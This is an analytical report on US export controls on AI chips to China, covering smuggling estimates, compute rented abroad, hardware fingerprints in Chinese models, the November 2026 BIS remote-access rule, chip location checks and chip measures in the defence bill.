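Laggards can benefit more easily from methods that the leader developed first. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that once one laboratory shows something is possible, others will put much more effort into reproducing it. Several did so after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Laggards can also wait for prices to fall. ChinaTalk notes that companies selling specialised training data often charge American laboratories a premium, then offer the data more widely and far more cheaply a few months later.

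No export rule limits Amazon's chips, yet its best open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December, nearly twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Compute is evidently not enough to put a company near the front. The two companies differ in many other ways, though, so Amazon's result doesn't rule out that Moonshot would gain from more chips.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

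Prices show that the controls have made chips scarce. The claim that controls have failed could still be right if scarcity makes little difference to the quality of Chinese models. To test that, one would want to see how model quality changes when one source of help disappears while the others stay the same.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made their models' step-by-step reasoning harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. If distillation has been closing the gap with American models, Chinese models should now fall further behind, including those from companies with relatively many chips, such as Alibaba. Coding may hold up better than other skills, because Chinese developers can still see the code an American model writes and the actions it takes, and can run tests to check whether the code works.

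The new limits on overseas compute should affect companies differently. If compute is the main constraint, Moonshot should slow down more than DeepSeek, which is moving its work to Huawei's chips. The limits and the safeguards against distillation came within weeks of each other. Sources attribute GLM-5.5's delay partly to the safeguards and expect the limits to prolong it. A wider gap in 2027 would therefore not by itself show which policy had caused it, and comparisons between companies will be more informative than the national average.

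Measuring efficiency requires comparing how much compute Chinese and American developers used to reach the same score at about the same time, and developers rarely publish enough to do that. If Chinese developers consistently used much less compute without copying American models' outputs, better methods would explain a good part of why the gap between Chinese and American models is small.

The hardest claim to test is that the gap would be smaller without controls. Large deliveries of H200s to some Chinese companies and not others would have come close to an experiment, but Beijing let in only about 10,000 per company. DeepSeek's failure to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025 is more direct evidence. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that officials had encouraged the company to use the chips and that the failure delayed the model. With free access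 to Nvidia's chips, DeepSeek would have had much less reason to try Huawei's.

### Why inference and experiments suffer first

A developer that runs short of chips can protect its next flagship model by cutting back on everything else. ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese demand allots about 431,000 H100-equivalents to inference and 128,000 to training. A company with the same mix could lose a fifth of its chips and keep training at full strength by reducing inference by about a quarter. Its models' test scores would not change, but customers would notice slower answers, stricter usage limits or higher prices, and the company would have less revenue to spend on chips.

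Experiments are also easy to cut. Before a long training run, researchers test many ideas on smaller models, and most fail. A laboratory with fewer chips tests fewer ideas each month, but the loss may not appear in its products until a generation or two later. The loss may hardly appear at all while the laboratory can follow American companies, because it can concentrate on approaches that have already worked elsewhere. It would become visible if American companies kept more of their methods and models to themselves, or if a Chinese company tried to take the lead.

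Reinforcement learning makes a chip shortage harder to avoid. Each attempt a model makes at a problem requires inference, so a developer that wants to train on its own model's answers, instead of answers distilled from other models, needs many more chips for training while customer demand is also growing.

A chip shortage may therefore show up in the time between releases before it shows up in the scores. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the American leaders when it came out. If Moonshot released a major model every six months and each started 95 days behind, its latest model would be about 186 days behind on average, because the gap grows until the next release. If it released one a year, with the same 95-day starting gap, the average would be about 277 days. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce both averages.

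## Smuggling and rented computing power abroad

Chinese companies can use restricted American chips without a licensed sale in three ways. They can buy chips smuggled into China, buy chips through subsidiaries abroad, or rent time on chips in other countries' data centres. Smuggling has been illegal since the controls began. The US government was much less clear about foreign subsidiaries and rented chips until 2026, and lawyers still dispute what the law required before then.

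### Estimates of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate of smuggling, puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and a Blackwell B200 as about 2.5. The central figure would be about a third of all the compute in China and at least seven times what Nvidia's licensed sales seem to have supplied in the quarter to October 2026.

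Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. One starts with chips that left the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody detected:

smuggled = alleged × share that reached China × accuracy of reports ÷ detection rate

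Almost all the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate comes from the share of smuggling that investigators are assumed to detect, which Epoch AI based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. A simplified version of the estimate shows this. If three-quarters of the chips in the largest reported case reached China, along with half of those in the second largest and all of those in the other cases, the reported cases account for about 191,000 H100-equivalents, or 153,000 if the reports are 80% accurate. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, which brings the total to about 610,000. If they detect 80%, the total is 190,000, and if they detect 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a similar range, 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000.

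The other method starts with sellers inside China. Reselling a banned chip is not illegal there, so many sellers advertise openly and journalists can count them. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. With a similar calculation for 2025, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Data on smuggling are weak, as online listings show. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The stock some sellers claimed to hold implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. But several sellers can advertise the same chips, or chips they only hope to obtain.

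| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its count of sellers on the CNAS method. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

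Customs data provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found in September that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices and mix of chips alleged in the largest US smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Countries' records often disagree when trade passes through a third port, because the importer records where the goods originally came from and the exporter records where they first went.

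Documents identify very few smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in six months of Chinese university and research purchases. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These records confirm the routes, but the claim that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips depends on a few very large allegations and on assumptions about what investigators missed.

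### The American prosecutions

Since Trump returned to office, US prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six investigations into chip smuggling, according to the Department of Justice (2026). The department puts the value of the chips in the billions of dollars.

Most of that value comes from one unproven case. Prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also say the front company had nowhere to install most of what it ordered. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, and assumes that between half and all of the servers reached China.

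In a smaller case, the Texas company Hao Global admitted in a plea deal to its part in a scheme that Epoch AI believes sent 1,776 H100s to China. That is about 1% of the chips in Epoch AI's list of cases. Allegations involving Supermicro and the Singapore company Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the list's computing power. If both proved false, the remaining cases would total about 30,000 H100-equivalents.

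The smugglers' methods are fairly simple. Tom's Hardware describes false shipping declarations, shell companies and the removal of chips from servers after an inspection. In one case, a $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. A single visit can confirm that the chips arrived, but someone could still remove them afterward.

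### Megaspeed

Megaspeed bought Nvidia hardware on a scale few companies in South-East Asia could match, and rented much of it to Alibaba. Bloomberg's review of trade records found that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of equipment since 2023, containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia's inspections located Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The allegation that Megaspeed diverted chips to China depends heavily on the difference of about 50,000 chips.

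Some of the missing chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

According to the official account, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The account does not establish the investigation's result.

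Alice Huang left Megaspeed in August 2025 and is reportedly in China, according to Raj in *Explained*. Most of the publicity around the case has come from her alleged relationship with Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Some US officials suspect that Chinese intelligence recruited her, but others doubt the evidence. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

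On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* in The Straits Times. BIS can list a company on that basis without proving it has diverted anything. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, belongs to Alibaba, which called the listing erroneous and denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips.

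The listing came 17 months after Nvidia cut off Megaspeed. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the department of delaying despite repeated warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had for months wanted Megaspeed on the list.

McGuire thinks the listing is still weak because BIS left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so he argues that the listing does almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disputes this for advanced chips, because a separate rule already puts them under US jurisdiction wherever they are made. For these chips, the listing adds a presumption that BIS will refuse a licence. McGuire's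 objection is stronger for less powerful foreign-made chips that the separate rule does not cover.

### Purchases by Chinese subsidiaries abroad

A Chinese company can open a subsidiary in Singapore and order chips there without smuggling anything into China. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that such a purchase needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China or Macau, wherever the buyer is.

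BIS insisted this was already the law. Its October 2023 rule required a licence for advanced chips sent to most countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or with a parent there. But Reuters' *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) described the guidance as closing a potential loophole that the Commerce Department had created a year earlier. Asia Times reported that overseas units of Chinese companies had been buying high-end servers freely.

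The dispute probably goes back to May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Some of the rule's provisions repeated or reinforced older guidance, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies could not tell whether those provisions still applied. A cautious exporter would have kept asking for licences, but a less cautious one could have argued for shipping without them.

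Estimates of smuggling exclude this trade, because chips in a subsidiary's data centre in Malaysia never enter China. The guidance is good evidence that officials thought the purchases were happening, but it does not show how large they were. It also did not cover a Chinese company that rented computing power from a Malaysian owner instead of buying chips through a subsidiary.

### Renting chips in third countries

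Remote access means using chips over a network while they stay in another country. To train a model this way, a developer sends or carries its data to the data centre, runs the job there and brings back the finished weights. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of training data and planned to take the resulting models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025).

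Renting grew because it appeared to be legal. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the 2023 rule did not expressly cover foreign data centres that sold computing time to Chinese companies. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Data centres there could serve Chinese customers without the cost and legal risk of smuggling.

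The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. That is about 90,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the highest estimate of Nvidia's licensed sales to all of China in the quarter to October 2026.

Chinese companies may rent about 940,000 H100-equivalents of computing power abroad, which would make renting a larger source than smuggling. This very rough estimate is the difference between two groups' figures. Based on Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025, plus 660,000 from smuggling. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million in total, including what they rent abroad. The difference could easily be wrong by several hundred thousand, because the two groups used different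 methods and ChinaTalk's total is itself very uncertain.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

Until November 2026, claims that leading Chinese developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on officials and anonymous sources. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, then found traces of the chips in published models. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* identifies six models with these traces, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Traces in earlier models from the same companies match the older Hopper chips.

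DePue's method relies on the random-looking numbers that a developer fills a model with at the start of training. Software calculates these numbers from a starting number called a seed. The chip splits this work among its processor cores, and the number of cores affects where each value ends up. Hopper chips have 132 cores, B200s and B300s have 148, and GB200s and GB300s have 152, so the same seed produces a different arrangement on each of these three groups.

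Training changes most of these numbers, but a few survive, for example in the parts of a model that represent words that never appeared in its training data. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for one that reproduced the surviving values. Sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation, and with that many attempts, chance alone should produce a match of about 8 sigma. The best evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma.

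He also repeated the calculation on actual chips. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an H100 did not match the model, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 matched and the B300 did not. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

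This is very strong evidence about which chips created the starting values. It is weaker evidence about training, since a developer could start a model on one group of chips and train it on another. It also doesn't show where the chips were or who owned them. An unusually configured AMD chip could produce the same pattern, though DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the others. Two days before the new BIS rule came out, Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* noted that renting Blackwells abroad did not seem to be illegal, so the models may not have involved smuggling.

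DePue estimated how many chips each training run needed from the size of the model, the amount of training data and an assumed run of two to three months. His best estimates range from 500–600 Blackwells for MiniMax-M3 to 2,000–3,000 for Kimi K3. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that the authors are not confident in these counts. Even so, the five runs he estimated total only about 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwells, or 2% to 4% of the computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. A developer needs far more chips to run experiments and serve customers, but a fairly small amount of smuggling is enough for the final training of a leading Chinese model.

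Several other developers apparently did not use Blackwells. The newest models DePue could test from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper chips.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS published a rule on remote access on 19 November 2026, effective the same day. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, an unusual statement because BIS normally writes these rules itself.

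The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies from China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. For H200s, the limit works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 chips

The limit for B200s is about 300 chips, so by DePue's best estimate every training run in his study would exceed it. A data centre could still run a useful service below the limit. For example, 758 H200s have enough memory for about 60 copies of Kimi K3.

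To stop companies from dividing one large project into several small ones, BIS applied the limit across "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected data centres. That would work well for inference or small experiments but badly for a large training run.

Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers indirect access, such as when a customer from another country uses the data centre to train models for a Chinese company. The exporter must obtain the results of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre refuses to share these results, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about the prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt.

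The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. An owner that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit needs permission for the change of use. Data centres that were already doing so must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or "face future export restrictions". American officials cannot easily shut down a data centre in Malaysia, but they can block its owner from buying the newer Nvidia chips it will want within a few years.

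There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. It suits companies such as ByteDance, whose apps depend on these systems. The chips must do nothing else, and a system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. The user must tell BIS the Chinese company's name and how much computing power is involved. An H200 used to recommend videos can also train a language model, so BIS will depend on the data centre to notice and report a change in use.

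The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, so Microsoft can expand in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor. Holland & Knight says a similar requirement, with its own exceptions, applies to the United Arab Emirates.

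BIS reviews these applications case by case, so the rule could become either a ban or a way to supervise rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that exporters will have to keep records of a data centre's customer checks. Those records would give Washington a much better idea of how much Chinese companies rent, even if it approved most requests.

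BIS also argued that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" had always covered chips that a Chinese company bought indirectly, or chips on which it remotely used more than half of the computing power. On this reading, many data centres in South-East Asia have needed licences for years, and BIS invited companies in breach to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions "contestable". A company facing a penalty could reasonably answer that BIS had watched the rental market grow for three years without clearly saying that such rentals were illegal.

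The House also seemed to see a gap in the law. It passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The act would let BIS control remote access as it controls exports. The November rule applies to shipments and changes of use abroad, so it appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States. The act could cover a Chinese company that rents those chips from an American cloud provider, and it would give BIS a firmer legal basis for controlling rentals.

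### What chip location checks can show

Inspectors cannot visit every data centre, so some members of Congress want chips to report where they are. The usual proposal measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that only it holds, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, which sets a limit on the distance:

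maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres of that server. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 20 milliseconds. A cheat can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as nobody has stolen its key.

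A slow reply is harder to interpret, since a congested network can make a chip in Malaysia look as far away as one in China. A chip that sends no reply might be in a smuggler's warehouse, broken or switched off. Regular checks would still have helped in the Megaspeed case, because investigators could have asked the company much sooner to explain why 50,000 chips did not reply, instead of comparing import records with site visits.

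Location checks do nothing about rented compute. If ByteDance uses a chip in Malaysia over the internet, the check will correctly show that the chip is in Malaysia. Washington also cannot use location checks to learn whether a licensed H200 in Shanghai is running a shopping app or doing work for a weapons laboratory.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a location-checking mechanism before export, starting 180 days after the bill became law. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. The Commerce Department would also study whether to require further security features. The bill does not prescribe a technique for checking location, so its value would depend on how often chips had to report their location and what BIS did about those that stopped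 reporting.

Nvidia already offers software, called Fleet Intelligence, that lets a data centre's owner monitor the temperature, power use, faults and location of its chips. Installation is optional, and Nvidia says it cannot use the software to shut a chip down. An honest cloud company could use it to prove where its chips are, but a smuggler would not install it. Making location checks compulsory would solve that problem, but Beijing has already objected to possible tracking features in the H20 and could treat the checks as another reason to refuse licensed chips.

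### Whether leaks count against the controls

If smuggling and renting have supplied about 1.6 million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents available to Chinese companies, more than half of their compute has come through gaps in the controls. Opponents of the controls can fairly ask what they achieved beyond making that compute more expensive. The Blackwell study supports this objection, since Chinese developers apparently got enough of the best American chips to train leading models soon after their release.

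But the same figures suggest that cutting off China's access to all smuggled and rented chips would lengthen the American lead by about four months, based on the estimate that each doubling of Chinese compute shortens it by about 3.2 months. Ending smuggling alone would add a little over one month, and ending rentals alone about two. These are upper limits, since Chinese companies would replace some of the lost compute with Huawei's chips or licensed H200s. The high prices of smuggled servers also suggest that the controls already raise costs for Chinese buyers.

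Supporters of licensed sales can argue that a legal supply would put smugglers out of business and give Washington some information about the buyers. There is some evidence that legal sales reduce smuggling. Epoch AI says demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall in July 2025, after Washington allowed H20 sales again. But an H200 is a poor substitute for a Blackwell, and Beijing has kept most licensed H200s out. For legal sales to displace smuggling now, Washington would have to license better chips and Beijing would have to let them in.

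Leaks are therefore a better reason to enforce the controls than to drop them, at least where enforcement is cheap. Rentals are the most promising target, because a large data centre is hard to hide and its owner depends on Nvidia for the next generation of chips. Smuggling is harder to stop, and Chinese developers will probably always be able to get the few thousand chips needed for one training run. Washington can realistically hope to limit how many models Chinese companies train and how many customers they serve, but not to prevent a particular well-funded developer from training a strong model.

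## Whether licensed sales can survive Congress

In early December 2026, House and Senate leaders agreed to put three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment into the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, covers sales of finished chips to China. Depending on its final wording, it could cancel every H200 licence BIS has issued or leave the January rule largely as it is. Negotiators had not published that wording by 5 December, and neither chamber had voted on it.

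### Who in Washington can stop a sale

BIS could end licensed sales fastest. It can restore the presumption of denial with a new rule, or refuse applications one at a time. It can also revoke licences it has granted, as it did in May 2024 with some of those that let Intel and Qualcomm supply Huawei. The president can order any of this, but Bessent said in November that the H200 policy would stay.

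To ban licensed sales, Congress has to pass a statute, which takes much longer than issuing a BIS rule. A new administration can replace a BIS rule in days, but a statutory ban lasts until it expires or Congress repeals it. Congress can instead leave the decision with BIS but make each licence slower to issue and easier for lawmakers to oppose.

The seller can stop too, as Nvidia did in November while its licences were still valid.

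### How the GAIN AI Act fell out of the 2025 defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets US military policy, has passed every year for half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. The House and Senate each draft a version, a small group of leaders negotiates a single text, mostly in private, and both chambers vote on the whole package.

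Banks and Warren proposed the GAIN AI Act in September 2025 as an amendment to the Senate's version of the defense bill (Congressional Record, 2025). The Senate passed it in October, in a package of amendments that its leaders considered uncontroversial. The act would have put American orders first and stopped chipmakers from offering foreign buyers better prices, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). But Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) reports that negotiators left the act out of the compromise text they released on 7 December. Trump announced the H200 sales the next day.

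Eastland reports that Nvidia led the lobbying against the bill, with White House support. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang said the most powerful chips should go to American companies, which was the purpose of Banks's bill. Banks then told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. When Banks reminded Huang that he had once called the bill "detrimental" to the United States, Huang said he did not recall the remark or know the bill's details.

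### The AI OVERWATCH Act's route to the defence bill

In January 2026, a few days before Mast's committee voted on his AI OVERWATCH Act, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill on social media over two days. Khawam reports that their posts shared phrases and a typing error. Several of the influencers had ties to a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns. Mast blamed Nvidia, but nobody has publicly established whether anyone paid for the posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

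One of the influencers, Laura Loomer, warned that a Democratic House under Hakeem Jeffries could use the bill to "greenlight" chip sales to China, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). But the bill only allowed Congress to block licences that the Commerce Department already wanted to grant, not to approve sales itself. David Sacks, who also opposed the bill, endorsed a post that accurately described it as an attempt to limit Trump's authority over chip exports. The committee approved the bill on 21 January by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present.

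Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced a companion bill in April. Mast offered his own version as an amendment to the House defence bill in June, but the bill the House passed contained nothing comparable, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

The Senate was more receptive. In July its leaders put all three chip bills into the manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes to the defence bill. *Tech* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, adds that Democrats voted the same day against opening debate on the bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. On 23 July, Senate leaders withdrew the motion to take up the bill, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

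The AI OVERWATCH Act seems to have reached the final negotiations without a floor vote in either chamber. The GAIN AI Act failed despite winning a Senate vote. At this stage, support from a few negotiators and the absence of determined White House opposition matter more than an earlier vote.

In September, Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to press Congress to drop the chip restrictions, according to a Politico report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. The companies had good access to Trump, since both chief executives had sat at his table the week before at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. On the other side, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed all three bills, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*.

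This time the White House helped write the bill. Mast said on 9 November that the White House had added provisions against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The administration had not endorsed the bill, but it would have had little reason to add provisions if it expected to block it.

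Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. He approved them on 3 December, and people familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bills had changed very little.

### What could still stop the defence bill

The chip measures now depend on disputes unrelated to chips. Twelve senators want to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Warren, one of the AI OVERWATCH Act's main sponsors, is among them.

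Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. He put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. He said this on the morning of 3 December, before Scott's approval became public, so the chance is probably higher now.

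West's argument is a little too strong. The NDAA authorises spending, but separate bills provide most of the money, so Trump could veto it without immediately cutting off the armed forces' funding. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, over provisions unrelated to chips, and Congress overrode him nine days later. That precedent is a better reason to expect him to sign, since Congress could override him again.

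### The two tiers of chips

The most complete public texts are the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced on 30 April, and Mast's June amendment. Both divide data-centre chips into "covered" chips, which BIS may license for China under conditions, and "restricted" chips, which it may not license.

A chip is covered if its TPP is at least 4,800. A less powerful chip is covered if its performance density is high enough, or if its memory bandwidth reaches 1,400 gigabytes per second. The new bandwidth limit would cover the H20, whose memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes per second.

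A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, the same line BIS drew in January. It is also restricted if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21. The H200's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, so:

performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

The H200 therefore stays in the covered tier, but it is only about 7% below the density limit. A Blackwell B200, with a TPP of around 40,000, is far above that tier.

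Another clause restricts any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is somewhat lower but its performance density is high enough. Nvidia could not sell China a new chip slightly weaker than the H200, although the H200 itself could still qualify. The chips China may buy would therefore become more outdated every year.

Both texts exclude products that the maker does not design or market for data centres. This exclusion could cover the three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered. If Nvidia sells them as workstation cards, the act may not apply to them, even if the buyers install them in data centres.

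### A ban of 18 months instead of two years

In the April and June texts, the ban on restricted chips has no end date. BIS could start changing the technical limits 24 months after the administration gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", but only with a majority vote of the departments that review export policy. The version in the July manager's amendment reportedly cut the ban from two years to 18 months.

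If the 18-month ban began when Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, it would end in late June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office. That would give him time to license Blackwells, which he has suggested China could have once they are outdated. A two-year ban would have left him less than a month to do so. If the ban does end in June 2028, Congress will have delayed Blackwell sales without deciding whether China should ever get the chips.

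### Conditions on H200 licences

For H200-class chips, BIS would have to send the application and proposed licence to one House and one Senate committee at least 30 days before approving the application. The minimum would be 60 days for applications sent between 10 July and 7 September, around the summer recess.

The April and June texts also require certifications that could block most sales. BIS would have to certify that the government has no information that the buyer has supported or will support, even indirectly, China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. The Pentagon's list links Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to the military, so an official could hardly make that certification for any of them. Those four companies received 31% of the chips BIS approved up to May.

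BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not harm America's advantage over China in total installed computing power. Every chip sent to China reduces that advantage slightly, so on a literal reading no sale would qualify. BIS could respond that a small reduction does no harm, but this would be harder to argue for a licence covering 150,000 chips.

*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), which summarises the July version, lists much milder certifications. Exports must not reduce American supply, divert foundry capacity, break existing rules on buyers and uses, or give unauthorised users remote access. These are close to the conditions in the January rule, under which BIS approved nearly 880,000 chips in less than four months.

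### Whether existing licences survive

The April and June texts would both terminate every licence already issued for covered chips going to Chinese companies. BIS would then have to refuse each new application within one business day until 14 days after Congress received the strategy. The administration would write the strategy, so it could keep the freeze short by finishing it quickly. But several departments would have to contribute, with the director of national intelligence coordinating, and the strategy would have to assess China's chip production in 2026 and 2027.

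| Version | New H200-class licences | Blackwell-class chips | Existing H200-class licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, April | Freeze, then strict certifications and 30 days' notice | Banned, no end date | Cancelled |
| Mast's amendment, June | The same, with a possible joint resolution to block a sale | Banned, no end date | Cancelled |
| Banks's summary, July | Milder certifications | Banned for 18 months | Not mentioned |

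The public record does not show whether the cancellation clause remained in the defence bill. Banks's summary describes the act as "codifying" the controls in the H200 rule, which would be odd wording if the act also voided every licence issued under that rule. But Banks presented the bill as supporting Trump's policy, so he had a reason to leave out a clause that overturned Trump's decisions. Eastland's account of the December agreement does not mention existing licences either.

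The clause probably disappeared when senators rebuilt the bill around Trump's policy in July. The milder certifications also suggest this, because it would make little sense to cancel licences and then invite the same buyers to reapply on similar terms. If so, the act would do more to limit future Blackwell sales than to stop current H200 sales.

If the clause did survive, roughly 750,000 of the chips approved by May would lose their licences, since Nvidia's licensed sales over the two quarters to October amount to at most about 122,000 chips. The number would be lower if AMD delivered many. China would lose far fewer chips in practice, because Beijing reportedly planned to admit fewer than 200,000.

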